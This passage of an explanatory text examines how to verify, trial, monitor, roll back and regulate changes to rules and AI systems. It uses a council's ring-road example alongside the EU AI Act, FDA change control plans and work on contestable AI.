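Kafalı and colleagues give one example and no experiment. The example starts from rules that reflect common practice before a 2003 revision of US privacy rules, and these satisfy only the first of four requirements. The program then revises the rules to give physicians another way to reach records in an emergency, require them to log out afterwards, and narrow the ban on disclosure to outsiders. Within the model, any revision the program suggests is certain to satisfy the requirement it addresses, but the program may miss other revisions that would work.

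The wording of a requirement needs care. Suppose the council writes

$$AG(request \rightarrow EF\ on\_road)$$

meaning that anyone who asks to use the ring road can eventually do so. The closed ramps pass this test, because they reopen every morning. The council has to add a time limit, such as 20 minutes, before the program will find the fault.

Kafalı and colleagues can also run the check with agents who break the norms. The requirement that physicians log out is met only if none of them forgets. A council could use the same method to learn which requirements depend on enforcement.

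A separate check compares the agent's design with the rules. In an example by Calinescu and colleagues, engineers let the care robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checking program finds that this design breaks a sound rule, because if someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, five minutes can pass before it calls for help.

A repair to a rule can also be lost before it reaches the software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a safeguard that enforces their repaired rule, but they omit the condition that the person must be responsive. A robot built to that description would again fail to call for help when the person is unconscious.

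### From old records to real drivers

Proofs cover a model, so the council also needs evidence about actual traffic. The easiest source is old records. The council can apply the new rules to journeys made before the change and count how many would have turned out differently. This is a good way to find out who would be affected, because records from before the ramps closed still include the 4,000 people who would be turned away. The program has to count their journeys as failures, because discarding them as impossible would leave these people out, as the success rate does.

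Replay cannot show how people will respond to a change. Suppose the council wants to close one of the busier ramps, which 300 cars use between five and six o'clock. The next ramp can admit 500 cars an hour and already receives 300. A replay keeps every other car where it was, so no queue appears. But if all 300 cars diverted to the next ramp, 600 would arrive there and 100 would still be waiting at six.

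A simulation can include such detours if it models how drivers choose a route. It may not predict how many drivers will divert, but it can show that a queue forms only if more than 200 do. The council then knows to count the drivers who divert in a trial.

A trial involves real drivers, and a few evenings may be enough to count the cars that divert. It is much less informative about rare events such as crashes. At two crashes a week, the council expects eight in a four-week trial, or 12 if the change makes crashes 50% more frequent. But even if the change has no effect, there is an 11% chance of 12 or more. The council would learn more from counting hard braking, which is far more common. A trial with one closed ramp also doesn't show what happens when ten close, because the next ramp may then be closed too.

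### Watching the change and undoing it

Once a change is fully in force, monitoring can reveal problems that the trial missed. Eberhardinger, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Model-driven synthesis of monitoring infrastructure for reliable adaptive multi-agent systems*, define a "corridor" of correct behaviour:

$$INV(\sigma) = \bigwedge_{\varphi} \varphi(\sigma)$$

Here σ is the state of the system, and each φ is a condition it must meet, such as "no more than 500 people have lost their way onto the road". The system is inside the corridor while every condition holds. A single failure takes it outside, so each monitor can check one condition without a view of the whole system.

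Eberhardinger and colleagues distinguish hard conditions from soft ones. If a hard condition fails, the system suspends normal work and reconfigures itself. If a soft condition fails, this can serve as an early warning. With a soft limit of 300 people and a hard limit of 500, closing one quiet ramp would trigger the warning, and closing a second would trigger the reconfiguration. Like the objectives, the monitors are limited to what somebody has written down, so they can't detect a problem that no condition covers.

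The simplest response is rollback, restoring the previous rules. The council has to keep the old version, decide beforehand what will trigger a return to it, and give someone the authority to order that return at short notice. But reopening a ramp does not help a resident who has already sold her car or given up a job across the city. The old rules may also no longer suit the road, for example if a bridge has cracked since. It therefore makes sense to close a ramp with a barrier for the first year instead of digging it up.

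### How regulators draw the line

Regulators face a similar choice with products that change after they go on sale. Reviewing every update would delay useful ones, but reviewing none could let a product gradually become something they had never approved. The European Union and the United States both give special treatment to changes that the maker planned in advance.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.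 If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these definitions but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

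Suppose a company sells a council a program that sets speed limits to prevent crashes. In the first assessment, the company documents that the program may learn to choose any limit between 40 and 60 km/h, and describes how the results will be tested. If the program then learns to choose 40 in heavy rain, it needs no new assessment. If the company later lets the program decide which ramps to close, the program needs a new assessment because it now has a new purpose, controlling who can use the road.

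However, the Act regulates the program rather than the road. If the council itself voted to close the same ramps, 4,000 people could lose access without any review under the Act.

The rules also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave outdated designs alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

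The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. A 2022 statute gave it the power to approve these plans, and its final guidance on them is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione), written when an earlier version of the guidance appeared, says a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), though some other changes still need one. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates the guidance to 18 August 2025 and quotes the FDA's statement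 that guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities.

Suppose a program flags likely pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals, as long as it still detects at least 90% of cases in every age group. The impact assessment predicts slightly more false alarms.

| New version | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Detects 93% of cases overall and at least 90% in every age group | Yes |
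| Detects 94% overall but only 82% in patients over 80 | No, because it fails the test for one group |
| Also flags lung tumours | No, because this is a new use and needs a new application |

The second version has a better average than the first. It fails only because someone included a separate test for each age group.

### Changes that nobody planned for

Plans are least useful when something unexpected happens. Suppose electric scooters start using the ring road, and the safe limit falls to 30 km/h. The council's program cannot set the limit to 30, because its documents allow only 40 to 60. A range of 10 to 130 would have included 30, but then the assessors would have approved almost any limit in advance.

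The company could instead write the plan around tests and let the program choose any limit that passes them. This handles unexpected limits better, but the tests also reflect the conditions when they were written. If the simulated traffic contains no scooters, a limit of 60 may still pass. A plan should therefore also state the conditions under which it no longer applies, such as a new type of vehicle on the road.

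Planning is even harder for agents that adapt to individual people because, as Calinescu and colleagues point out, a user's preferences may be unknown until the agent is in use. They describe it as an open problem to keep formal guarantees while norms change at runtime. In the examples by Feng and colleagues, checking a set of rules takes less than a minute, so a program could check the new rules before each change, but proving that the agent follows them is a separate task.

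### Keeping the power to object

Since objectives, tests and plans all have gaps, people need a way to contest a change and have it reversed. The people it harms may be the first to discover what the council forgot to measure. Kudina and van de Poel summarise a framework by Alfrink and colleagues for "contestable AI", which includes human review and treats dissent as a way to improve a system. They also mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency's AI system wrongly classified many citizens as high-risk.

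Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, propose a structure for this and apply it to hospital triage. A program called a connector, which the patient controls, communicates her wishes and lets her intervene. A second program, the mediator, checks the law and looks for compromises, and an ethics committee audits the arrangement. They have not tested it. They hope that people and systems will be able to react to changes without explicit awareness or formal approval. That would suit minor updates, but people can't contest a change they don't know about, so a hospital should announce any change that takes an option away from patients.

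On the ring road, people who have no car on it must also have the right to object. The council also has to decide whether a change stays in force while it considers an objection. If every complaint suspended a new rule, the taxi firm could block any speed limit it disliked. The council could reopen a ramp at once when a resident shows that she has lost her only way onto the road, but keep a new speed limit in place while it reviews a complaint about it.

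Some people will never complain, because they lack the time or don't know how. The council can look for them by calling random people from a list of those who used the road before the change. If 40% of the people on the list have been shut out, ten calls have a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one of them. For a group that makes up 1% of travellers, such as wheelchair users, the council would need about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one, so it should contact such groups directly.
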